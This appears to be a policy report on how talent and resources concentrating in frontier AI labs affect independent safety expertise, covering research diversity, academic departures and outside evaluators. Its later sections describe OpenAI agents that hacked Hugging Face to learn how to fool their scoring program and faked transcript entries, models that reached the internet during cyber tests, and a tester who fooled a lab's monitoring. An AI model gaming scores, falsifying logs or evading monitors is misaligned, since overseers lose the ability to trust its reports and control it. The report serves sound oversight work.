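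Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, measured the variety of AI research in the years before chatbots became popular. They picked out the AI papers from an online archive of 1.84 million scientific papers, which ran to August 2020, and used software to sort them into several hundred topics. They then measured variety in three ways. "Balance" is how evenly the papers are spread over the topics. The Weitzman measure adds up how different the topics are from each other and ignores how many papers each one has. The Rao-Stirling index combines the two. It takes every pair of topics, multiplies their shares of the papers by the distance between them, and adds up the results:

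Σ pᵢ pⱼ dᵢⱼ

Suppose a field has four topics, each at a distance of 1 from the others. If each has a quarter of the papers, the index is 0.75. If one topic grows to 85% and the others shrink to 5% each, the index falls to 0.27. The Weitzman measure stays the same, because all four topics still exist.

Balance and the Rao-Stirling index rose strongly after 2012 and stagnated from 2017, while the Weitzman measure generally levelled off earlier. Klinger and his co-authors got broadly similar results when they changed the sample and the sorting method, though some versions showed a decline. Variety had therefore stopped growing, which is a weaker result than the narrowing they raise as a question in their title.

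They also repeatedly drew 1,000 papers with a company author and 1,000 without one, and the company papers were less varied on every measure. The difference is less certain when they compare 188 organisations. Most of their 18 estimates suggest that companies are narrower, but only five are statistically significant. After adjusting for output, the narrowest organisations included leading universities (MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon) as well as Google and Microsoft, though the estimates for individual organisations are very imprecise.

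Klinger and colleagues point out that a field can stagnate if every organisation in it broadens into the same topics. A lab with many projects may therefore still resemble its rivals. Company papers concentrated on deep learning and on uses such as language, image recognition and advertising. They also focused more than other papers on adversarial attacks, in which someone alters an input to make a model produce errors, so a narrower range of topics doesn't have to mean less work on safety.

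*Towards Industrial Convergence*, a more recent study of about 9,000 papers with published code in four areas of AI, found a similar gap. Papers by university researchers alone had more varied topics in all four areas. Papers with at least one company author combined topics in more conventional ways, and joint teams resembled company teams. The comparison can't show whether companies steer their university partners or choose partners who already work on what interests them.

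There is better evidence from biology that dominant researchers can keep a field on one path. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Pierre Azoulay and colleagues studied 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active. Such deaths are rarely related to the state of a field, so they work somewhat like an experiment. After a star died, the star's collaborators published less in the field, while people who had never worked with the star published about 8% more. These newcomers, who had apparently been reluctant to challenge the star, drew on different earlier work, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited.

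The size of the effect won't carry over to leading AI labs, because they have models and chips as well as prestige, and none has suddenly disappeared. But if outsiders avoid questions that a leading lab seems to own, the share of work done outside those labs overstates how much independent thinking there is.

Shared methods matter for safety mainly because they can cause correlated failures across labs. In Choi and colleagues' model, similar technology can also lead firms to release products too early. One advantage of shared methods is that a precaution that works on one lab's models will probably work on another's.

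### Whether they study the same risks

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. The companies contributed to 383 of them, about a third. Their share of the whole field must be smaller, because the sample leaves out every other university. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety papers than any of the six universities.

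The companies concentrated on aligning models and testing them before release, while universities did most of the research on bias. Strauss and his co-authors then searched a larger set of papers on generative AI for words connected with eight areas where products already in use might do harm. They found such words in only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers. The table converts their counts into rates.

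| Area | University papers per 1,000 | Company papers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 14.8 | 5.9 |
| Misinformation | 14.8 | 5.2 |
| Finance | 10.1 | 5.9 |
| Factual and coding errors | 7.8 | 15.7 |
| Persuasion, flattery, addiction and reward hacking | 4.5 | 3.9 |
| Advertising and hiring | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| Audits, disclosure and standards | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Copyright | 0.8 | 1.3 |

Companies published much less than universities on medicine and misinformation, and about twice as much on errors. The two groups hardly differed on persuasion and audits, though the companies' rates on those topics are based on only six or seven papers each. Neither group had a paper on addiction to chatbots or on the relationships people form with them. Universities therefore share several of the companies' gaps, so moving researchers out of the labs might not fill them.

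A keyword search can miss papers that use other words, and published papers leave out what companies investigate privately. Some of the neglected areas, such as copyright, have little to do with large-scale harm. Safety made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'.

Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial incentives and a school of thought that prioritizes unlikely but catastrophic events. They think this outlook spread through the labs and later into university research centres. Someone who considers such catastrophes fairly likely would call the same pattern sensible. Counting papers can't settle that disagreement, which is about the researchers' beliefs.

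### Whether staff share beliefs about danger

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seven worked at frontier labs, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics and five worked elsewhere. The interviews were mainly about AI that can do AI research. Some people expect this to lead to an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems design ever better successors without needing human help.

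All seven frontier researchers said they regularly discussed the automation of AI research at work. Academics had often given it little thought, and some considered the subject bad for a career. One doctoral student said that raising it in academic circles risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Lab researchers mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. But the groups largely agreed about the danger, since 20 of the 25 people ranked this automation among the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

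The sample is small and far from random. Field and his co-authors invited 182 people, some of whom they found by searching for papers on self-improving AI, and asked participants to suggest others. The academics they reached were probably more interested in the subject than most academics, so the real gap could be wider. Even in a random sample, seven out of seven would be weak evidence of unanimity. If only 65% of frontier researchers had such discussions, seven chosen at random would all report them about 5% of the time.

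The participants offered several explanations for the gap. A former lab researcher said that people inside the labs had watched one objection after another turn out to be false. If so, lab staff have better information. Others said that strong believers tend to leave academia for the labs, so the labs may collect people who already agree. Sceptics added that labs have a reason to exaggerate because they need to impress investors.

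Academics face pressures too. A professor described scepticism as part of academic culture, and a lab researcher thought academics feared losing funding if they took the subject seriously. Researchers outside the labs may therefore share a different bias, which is useful for catching the labs' mistakes but doesn't mean the outsiders are right.

Two details suggest that information does not fully explain the agreement. The four former lab researchers had mixed views about how clear the path was, although they too had seen a lab from the inside. A professor from China said that Chinese AI companies concentrate on making money from applications and give little thought to AI taking over the world. If people doing similar work elsewhere believe different things, local culture probably accounts for some of the agreement in California. But both details have other explanations, since doubters may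 be more likely to leave a lab, and Chinese developers were behind the leading American ones and had seen less.

Frontier researchers also disagreed among themselves. One expected gradual change, while another compared the result of self-improvement to an event horizon that nobody can see past. They seem to agree more on the importance of the question than on its answer.

Amodei's later account of AI helping to build its successors gives some support to the lab researchers' view. But people who correctly predict a system's capabilities may still misjudge its safety.

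### A small group judging its own system in secret

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, expects insiders to make that mistake. In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, he estimates that labs usually announce a capability three to nine months after they first have it. He expects labs to hide artificial general intelligence for longer, because their leaders will fear rivals, a public backlash and being shut down. Only a few dozen people would then be responsible for finding out whether the system was aligned. A similarly small group of executives and government officials would decide which of their warnings to take seriously.

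Kokotajlo thinks hurried development will produce many faults. Engineers can find and fix most kinds, but a system might hide some. A single hidden fault could be catastrophic in a system more capable than people. The people judging the system would also want to believe they had not been reckless. He concludes that the most likely outcome is a misaligned system that its makers think is aligned.

Some researchers share his expectation of secrecy. Of the 20 people who gave Field and colleagues a clear view, half expected labs to keep models that can do AI research in-house, and only four expected labs to release them publicly.

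It is less certain that a small, biased group will reach a wrong answer. The physicists who checked whether an atomic bomb could ignite the air were also a small group working in secret, and they correctly concluded that it could not. Kokotajlo uses the same example, but predicts that the arguments about AI will involve fewer calculations and more speculation. The distinction is reasonable, since nobody can calculate an AI system's intentions the way the physicists calculated heat.

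A larger staff might not help much if its members think alike. Suppose n reviewers each estimate a danger, their errors are typically the same size, and the correlation between any two people's errors is ρ. Their average is then only as accurate as the average of

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent reviewers. If ρ is 0.2, a figure chosen for illustration, 30 reviewers are worth 4.4 independent ones and 300 are worth 4.9. Adding five equally well-informed outsiders, whose errors are independent of everyone else's, would roughly double that if the lab weighted their views properly. But if the outsiders' errors were typically twice as large, the five would add only 1.25. A lab that wants a good second opinion therefore needs outsiders who think differently and who also know enough about the system.

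Kokotajlo wants labs to publish what their best internal systems can do, along with a safety case, a written argument that a system is safe. He also wants labs to give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access and to let employees criticise the safety case in public. He used to oppose such openness because he thought it would intensify the race, but he now believes rivals are already racing about as hard as they can.

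A reader commenting on *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* objected that disclosure would still help other American companies raise money and show them which research directions work. Another replied that the force of this objection depends on whether labs spend less on safety when their rivals are closer. In Armstrong's race model they do, at least when every team knows the others' capabilities, so the objection deserves some weight.

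More labs would not remove the problem. If nine labs each relied on 30 people working in secret, nine small groups would be judging their own systems. One group might notice a fault that the others had missed, but the others would benefit only if it told them.

### How agreement can help

Shared beliefs can also help good safety habits spread quickly. If managers at every lab already think a model might deceive its developers, someone who invents a test for deception doesn't have to persuade each of them that the problem exists. One frontier researcher told Field and his co-authors that their lab's leaders themselves raised worries about self-improving AI and encouraged staff to think about them.

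The spread of safety frameworks from Anthropic to the other leading labs fits this argument fairly well, although government pressure also contributed. The same labs later retreated from their promises to pause, which suggests that labs that think alike can also pick up bad habits from each other.

### What evidence would separate knowledge from a bubble

Researchers could survey AI scientists about AI's dangers before they join a lab and again a year later, and ask the same questions of people who turned down similar offers. If those who join already hold the labs' views, selection explains the agreement. If they change their minds after joining, the cause could be new information or pressure to conform. Comparing staff who can use unreleased models with colleagues who can't would help distinguish the two, and labs that compartmentalize their work already have both groups.

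A lab could also show its unpublished results to sceptical academics. If most of them moved towards the lab's view, the lab's researchers probably held that view because they had better information. If most of the academics didn't move, at least one side must be relying on something other than those results.

Forecasts are another test. One frontier researcher in the interviews assumed that the length of task AI agents can complete doubles every four months, and guessed that reaching 40-hour tasks would take another five doublings, which would be in the spring of 2027. If both groups recorded many such predictions, we could compare their accuracy and see which group was too confident. But good forecasts of capability would not show that insiders can recognise a dangerous system.

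To test that, someone trusted by all sides could hide known faults in a model, and teams from two labs and a university could search for them separately. Suppose each lab team misses 30% of the faults. If their misses are independent, about 9% of the faults will escape both teams. If nearly 30% escape both, the teams are overlooking the same faults, and Kokotajlo's worry becomes more serious if the university team finds them. If the university team finds almost none of them, similar thinking inside the labs is doing less harm than he fears, at least for the kinds of fault that someone thought to hide.

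## What the move from universities to industry does to independent expertise

A university team can catch mistakes that lab teams share, but only if universities still employ people who know enough to look for them. Companies have been hiring such people away for more than a decade. Economists have measured the effects on students, papers and patents fairly well, but nobody has measured the effect on safety.

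### How many people leave

In 2010, new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada went to companies and universities in nearly equal numbers. By 2020, about 70% went to companies. *Towards Industrial Convergence* cites the same share from Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson's 2023 study of industry's role in AI research. The table uses survey figures that Stanford HAI published in 2026.

| Year | To companies | To universities | To government |
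|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 76 | 72 | 6 |
| 2020 | 153 | 61 | 5 |
| 2022 | 280 | 79 | 3 |
| 2023 | 278 | 103 | 7 |
| 2024 | 288 | 145 | 9 |

The share of new PhDs who joined companies peaked at 77% in 2022 and fell to 65% in 2024. Companies hired about as many as before, while universities hired nearly all of the additional graduates. Stanford HAI thinks this challenges the idea of a "brain drain". It does for new graduates, but the survey doesn't cover professors, and someone who takes a temporary university post may join a lab two years later. The government figures are the most discouraging for anyone who wants officials to examine frontier models.

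*Attention and Money Is All You Need*, by Ufuk Akcigit and colleagues, reports that the share of US researchers of all ages working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. The paper counts every employer other than a university or college as industry, including hospitals, banks and nonprofit evaluators. Many of these industry researchers don't work for a frontier lab, so the share of researchers outside those labs must be larger than the 32% at universities and colleges.

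The share of academic AI researchers who left universities each year rose from 2.2% to 3.4% over the 2010s and early 2020s. Without replacements, a department would lose 20% of its researchers in ten years at the lower rate and 29% at the higher one. Some of these exits are probably students finishing their degrees, since the data include anyone on a university payroll who has published a paper. Among researchers under 40, the rate reached 6.6% in 2021.

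Pay is an obvious reason to leave universities for industry. Between 2001 and 2021, the inflation-adjusted annual earnings of the top 1% of AI researchers in industry rose from $595,000 to $1.94 million, while those of the top 1% in universities rose from $301,000 to $392,000.

Far fewer professors than students leave for industry. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020), a workshop report, cites a count by the economists Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin of 221 professors at North American universities who took industry jobs between 2004 and 2018, or about 15 a year. De Agostini (2026) reports in *Intelligenza artificiale* that The Atlantic has since found over 80 current and former professors at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind. The true number is probably higher. But The Atlantic's count includes physicists, economists and philosophers, and it covers people who work at the labs now, whenever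 they arrived, so it can't show whether professors are leaving faster than before.

### What happens to the students

The strongest evidence of harm to universities comes from *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* (Gofman and Jin, 2024), which examined whether students founded fewer AI start-ups after their university lost AI professors. An early version related the number of future AI entrepreneurs graduating in a given year to the number of tenured professors who had left four to six years before (2012 to 2014 for students graduating in 2018). When departures were one standard deviation higher, 13% fewer graduates went on to found AI companies. The affected students' start-ups also raised less money.

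Gofman and Jin think the most likely reason students founded fewer start-ups is that they learned less about AI. Two details in Simon Business School's *The AI brain drain* fit this explanation. The effect was largest for students who enrolled after the professor had left, and it was larger for doctoral students than for undergraduates and master's students. A boom in a city's technology industry might also lead companies to hire professors and offer students jobs that were better than founding a start-up, but Gofman and Jin report evidence that such local shocks are unlikely to explain their results.

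A shortage of start-ups is not a safety problem in itself, and people who want fewer companies competing in AI might welcome it. The finding matters here because students who learn less about AI are plausibly also less likely to become good evaluators or regulators. However, Gofman and Jin counted only entrepreneurs, and the departures in their data end in 2018.

### What the movers publish

Akcigit and his co-authors compared researchers who moved from a university to industry with researchers who moved from one university to another. This is better than comparing movers with people who stayed, because everyone in the study had chosen to change jobs. They matched the researchers by field, age and year, and found no sign that the two groups had been following different trends before they moved. Three years after the move, relative to the comparison group, those who went to industry were publishing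 about 65% fewer papers a year and obtaining 530% more patents. Their chance of publishing anything in a given year fell by about a third, so many continued to publish, but less often.

The design supports a causal reading, but someone who has already decided to stop writing papers may choose a company for that reason, and their earlier publications wouldn't reveal the decision. The figures also cover moves made between 2004 and 2018, when companies such as Google published much more freely than they do now. De Agostini presents the 65% fall as a sign of today's secrecy, but the fall could well be larger for people joining closed labs now.

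There is less agreement about the quality of what movers write. *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2025) found that researchers' work tended to become less novel and less influential after they moved. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), a review of such studies, reports that this 2025 study followed 143,000 researchers and also found that movers' work became less disruptive, meaning that later papers were less likely to cite it in place of the older work it built on.

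Part of this decline might have happened anyway. Young, highly cited researchers are the most likely to leave, and a researcher hired at the peak of her success will often do less well afterwards wherever she works. Schneier reports that top-cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times as likely to move the following year as ten-year veterans with average citations. An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2021), partly answers this objection. It used a comparison group and found that movers' citations rose at first, then declined as they spent longer in industry. A return to average alone wouldn't produce the initial rise.

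*Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (2026), however, cites a 2024 study in which company teams' papers were more likely than others to be disruptive and highly cited. Both findings can be true if companies hire very strong researchers who then do somewhat less original work than before.

The papers that companies publish have become more open. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) examined five AI conferences from 2014 to 2024. It found that the share of papers with a company author has fallen since a peak between 2018 and 2021, while those papers' documentation has improved relative to that of purely academic papers. One explanation the researchers suggest is that companies now submit mainly work that no longer gives them a competitive advantage. If so, judging the companies' openness by their published papers would miss the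 work they kept back.

None of these studies separates out papers that concern safety or criticise a company, so they can't show whether such work falls when researchers move. The indirect evidence is mixed. De Agostini reports that what the labs still publish tends to concern safety rather than the capabilities of their most advanced models, and Strauss and colleagues found that safety made up a larger share of company papers than of university papers. But in *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* (Tiku, 2026), Brad Carson, a former university president, said former academics had sent him policy papers their new employers wouldn't let them publish. Carson didn't name the companies, so nobody can check the claim. However, he chairs a political fund backed by Anthropic and by employees of leading AI firms, and he had little to gain by inventing it.

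### Losing people and losing access

Suppose a professor of computer security turns down every offer from the labs. She can test a lab's released model through an ordinary customer account, but she can't test the stronger model the lab uses internally, search the training data for the cause of a fault, or repeat a training run to see whether the fault comes back. Her university has kept her expertise, but without that access she can't check many of the lab's most important claims.

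Universities seem to have lost the means to build large models faster than they have lost researchers. *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, reports that academic labs working alone developed about 65% of large machine-learning models in the early 2010s and less than 10% in the 2020s. The academic share of AI researchers fell much less, from 52% to 32%, over a longer period. The main reason universities have fallen behind in building models is the cost of training. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, which argues for a well-funded public alternative to the labs, the entrepreneur Andy Konwinski writes that a new frontier model now costs billions of dollars to train, so the universities behind many of the original breakthroughs can't afford to build on them at that scale.

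Lab staff also have better tools. Chandar and Frazier, explaining why they stayed in academia, note that people in the labs use models months ahead of those available to the public. They report that AI agents at OpenAI now do the equivalent of 3.1 days of work for each day of human labour. Academics can pay for released models and get some of the same help, but they may check a lab's claims more slowly than the lab produces new ones.

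Companies also decide the terms on which outsiders use their models. Konwinski describes an Anthropic policy under which a product could silently give worse answers to users who appeared to be training competing systems. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism. It was aimed at competitors, but an academic who trains small models on a large model's answers might have been mistaken for one, with no way of knowing that her results were wrong.

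The distinction matters when choosing a remedy. Higher university salaries might keep the security professor in her post, but they wouldn't let her see an unreleased model. Public computing programmes would let her train her own models but wouldn't give her access to a company's. Giving academics more access could improve scrutiny even if no researcher came back from industry. In *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Chesterman and Loy (2026) argue that universities should concentrate on judging the quality and reproducibility of research rather than try to compete with companies at the frontier. For frontier models, that plan depends on access, because nobody can reproduce a result without the system that produced it.

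When professors who supervise open-model projects leave universities for industry, their former colleagues can be left with fewer models they can examine freely. In July 2026, Sanmi Koyejo, a Stanford professor, joined Meta. One of his doctoral students had developed the open model Marin 32B, according to *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*, 张's summary of reporting by The Information.

### Company money and double posts

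Working for a university doesn't make a researcher independent of the labs. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) examined papers on language processing, the field that produced today's chatbots. About 28% had at least one author affiliated with a company, and nine-tenths of those also had authors from outside industry. Many of the academics best qualified to assess a company's language model have probably written papers with a company's staff.

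Companies have often given money to the universities they hired from. 이's Korean newspaper article *연구실서 빅테크로… 기업에 쏠리는 AI 인재·연산자원* gives several examples. In 2013 Google bought a three-person start-up founded by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI at the University of Toronto, and gave his research group there $600,000 just before announcing the purchase. The next year, Google DeepMind hired seven Oxford researchers, including three professors who kept their Oxford posts, and gave the university millions of dollars in research funding.

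Joint posts at a university and a company soften the loss of faculty, because professors who hold them can keep teaching. They also give the department a financial reason not to offend the company. The same person may speak both as an academic and as a company employee. Tiku reports that Chad Jones, an economist on leave from his university to work at Anthropic, joined a Federal Reserve task force on AI in July 2026. Anthropic said he was serving as an independent expert.

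Academics who take no company money may still hope for a job at an AI company. Stephen Casper, a Harvard professor who has promised never to work for a big technology company, told Tiku that most people on his former floor at MIT had at least imagined working for Anthropic. He thinks this restricts what researchers choose to study and recommend. Casper would accept a lab's money if it came through a third party, because federal science funding has become uncertain. A rule against all company funding might therefore leave some critics with no funding.

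There is little evidence that company money changes the research itself. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that industry-funded papers cite one another 2% more often than they cite other work, and that they rely more on recent papers. These small differences in citation habits don't show that the papers' conclusions favour the funders. A better test would be to give the same model to funded and unfunded researchers and compare the faults they report.

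### What the labs gain, and who comes back

Some safety research is hard to do outside industry labs. When Anca Dragan, a Berkeley professor, joined Google DeepMind, she said she needed the data, computing power and budget that frontier safety research requires, 爱范儿 reports. Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at Toronto, announced that he was joining OpenAI's safety division minutes after winning the most prestigious award in his field, according to Tiku. If either of them finds a fault and persuades colleagues to fix it before release, they will have achieved something that an outside paper might have achieved too late or not at all.

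This argument is strongest for people who do safety work that depends on unreleased models and who have some influence over how the lab responds. It is weaker for people who could do the same work on an open model, or whom the lab later reassigns to making its models more capable. Akcigit and his colleagues' data can't distinguish these cases, because a researcher who stops publishing to fix dangerous faults in private looks the same as one who stops to design advertisements.

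Some researchers return to academia. In Akcigit and colleagues' data, about 70% of those who left were still in industry within five years, so up to 30% may have gone back. Returning researchers could teach students how frontier models work and tell outsiders which of the labs' claims deserve checking, though confidentiality agreements and company shares could limit their independence.

The return rate may be falling. According to 张, Berkeley computer scientist Joey Gonzalez expects most colleagues now on leave at the labs to stay there. He says he would find it very hard to give up a company's computing resources and go back to working with poorly equipped graduate students. This is one professor's guess, but the 70% figure comes from data that end in 2021, before the gap in resources had grown so wide.

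Gofman and Jin's method could be adapted to measure how these moves affect safety. Researchers could count the serious faults that university teams report in released models and see whether the number falls at universities that lose AI professors. They would also need to know how many faults those professors found inside the labs before release. Only the labs have those records, and a study without them would miss what the labs gained from hiring the professors.

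## What outside evaluators can and cannot check

Outside evaluators see some of what labs keep from professors. They have run unreleased models, read internal records and, since October 2026, had desks inside a frontier lab. But there are few of them, and the lab usually decides what they may examine.

### Who does the checking

Britain's AI Security Institute and America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models under voluntary agreements with developers. The EU AI Office has more legal power under the AI Act, which lets it demand documents from developers, evaluate models itself and fine companies that break the rules.

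Independent research groups do much of the most detailed work. METR studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. Apollo Research looks for models that might secretly work against their developers, and Redwood Research develops ways to control such models. Labs also bring in commercial firms. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI had the security company CrowdStrike check its key findings, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

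METR's website lists 25 technical staff and seven operations staff, besides its leaders and policy staff. Anthropic alone had 5,300 employees at the end of September, and Zeki Data's count of researchers and advanced engineers at ten companies is more than 800 times the size of METR's technical staff. METR told donors in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) that each of its main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026. Meta's reported four-year offer to a single researcher averages enough per year to fund 12 lines of work at that level.

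METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from frontier lab employees, so it can't match the labs' pay, but it can still recruit. Its *Progress Report* (2026) describes new hires from top doctoral programmes and strong interest from candidates, although a report to donors is likely to emphasise good news.

The evaluators also overlap. Britain's institute helps fund METR, and the EU AI Office pays METR for technical help. Ryan Greenblatt was Redwood's chief scientist when he and two METR researchers investigated the Hugging Face attack in August, and METR now lists him among its staff. There are therefore fewer independent opinions than organisations.

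### Six days at OpenAI

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe their examination of the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. On 29 July they agreed with OpenAI to investigate seven questions, including which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether the agents hid their actions. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July. The investigators could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach or the company's planned fixes. The scope also excluded the agents' use of similar message boards during training since May and their continued intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

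The three investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but the company invited them back twice and they spent six days there in total. They could not search its systems themselves, so they asked for data and spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts it had selected for signs of intrusion. Before the third visit, it ran a simple search for agents that had used the message board, which produced 1,196 transcripts. The second set was better evidence, because transcripts chosen for signs of intrusion can't show how many agents saw the board and stayed out of the attack.

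To check whether anything was missing, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the board's relevant activity. This is a good test for accidental gaps, but it would not catch a company that had removed the same episode from both the messages and the transcripts. The investigators saw no sign of that.

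OpenAI had already disclosed the message board at a security conference on 5 August, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The investigators showed that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. One or two agents had earlier been believed responsible, according to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

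Wijk and his co-authors also explained why the agents broke into Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and they broke in mainly to learn how to fool the program that would score their work. OpenAI released its own report the same day. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* criticizes OpenAI's report for quoting almost none of the agents' reasoning, which the outside report quotes at length.

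Evaluators and the labs' own safety teams rely heavily on transcripts, but the investigators found that the agents could falsify them. The agents wrongly believed that the scoring program would read their transcripts, so they worked out how to make a transcript show one command while they ran another. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained such false entries. All the entries found were small, obvious tests, but the investigators couldn't rule out subtler ones.

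The transcripts were also far too long for three people to read. Many ran to millions of tokens, or word fragments. Two million tokens is roughly 1.5 million words, or 100 hours of reading at 250 words a minute. The investigators therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, using about $400,000 of free credit from OpenAI. The model made mistakes, tended to accept the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, and might have lied without anyone noticing. It also had a conflict of interest, because it was one of the two models involved in the attack and accounted for about 5% of the agents. Another developer's model would have avoided that conflict, but OpenAI would have had to let a competitor's system process its confidential records.

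The investigators couldn't run the main model behind the attack, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. The investigators also couldn't study how training had produced the behaviour. One researcher pointed out that agents had learned in training to collaborate with other agents, which could explain why they took orders from each other, but this question was outside the investigation's scope. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. Without that access, outsiders can establish much of what happened but can't say whether a lab's changes to training will prevent a repeat.

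### One contractor for several labs

Some outside evaluators help run the tests as well as judge the results. Irregular, a security company that measures how well models can hack, has worked with OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Anthropic's breaches of outside organisations happened during evaluations with Irregular. IT Brief New Zealand reports that Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations the day it found transcripts suggesting models might have reached the internet. A problem with one contractor's tests interrupted a whole category of safety testing at a leading lab.

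The Hugging Face attack came from tests that OpenAI ran on its own systems, so the two incidents don't show one contractor failing at two labs. An arrangement like Irregular's could still produce such a failure. When labs share a contractor, there are fewer separate chances of a badly set-up test, but one mistake can affect all of them. The contractor can also fix a mistake for every client after one of them notices it.

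Irregular was conducting its own investigation of the breaches, and Anthropic said it was also talking to METR. A lab that wants a second opinion on its usual tester has few other organizations it can ask.

### Evaluators with desks inside the lab

An embedded evaluator works inside a lab for weeks or months, with access similar to an employee's. METR tried this earlier in 2026, before the labs made their pledges in September. One of its researchers spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. An outsider with a customer account could not have run that test.

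More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want labs to give embedded evaluators the same access as senior staff doing similar work, and to let them report directly to the board. The signatories say evaluators should control what they write, have no other significant business with the lab, and be safe from lawsuits or lost funding if their findings are unwelcome. They also want each lab to admit several organisations, which could then disagree with one another in public.

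By December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had both announced partners. The table gives terms reported by NDTV in *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* and by Mowshowitz.

| Evaluator | What it can examine | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, six people | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Its findings without approval; it can publicly dispute Anthropic's redactions |
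| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, six people for four months | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports; what staff say only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Some findings; its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

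OpenAI also chose METR, which will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and Transluce, another independent evaluator. Anthropic is working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture.

Only METR's arrangement at Anthropic comes close to meeting the Forum's conditions. SecureBio doesn't control publication, although Anthropic says it may extend SecureBio's rights later. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks like contract work, and he relays a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, but a lab that can afford to buy its evaluator could do that instead of disputing its findings.

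Evaluators can lose their independence even if they take no money from the labs. The labs choose who gets access, so an evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism. METR refuses the labs' money but uses large amounts of free computing from them. If it had paid for the $400,000 of credit in the Hugging Face investigation, six days' work would have cost 8% of what it hoped to spend on a main line of work in a year. Evaluators may also share the labs' assumptions. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some of them for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has long worried about AI. Such ties don't make a finding wrong, but they are a reason to want evaluators from other backgrounds too.

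Interviews depend on whether staff feel free to talk. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for violating its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a reprint of a CNBC story, quotes one of the two, Mikita Balesni, as saying that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. If so, evaluators' interviews would be less useful, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

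### A public disagreement with the host

METR has shown that an evaluator can contradict a lab that gives it access. From 12 August to 29 October, its staff worked at Anthropic to assess whether AI was speeding up the company's research. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and included some 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as three.

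KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also found Anthropic's public risk report had understated the acceleration. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, weeks before Anthropic sold shares to the public, when the company had good reason to avoid bad publicity.

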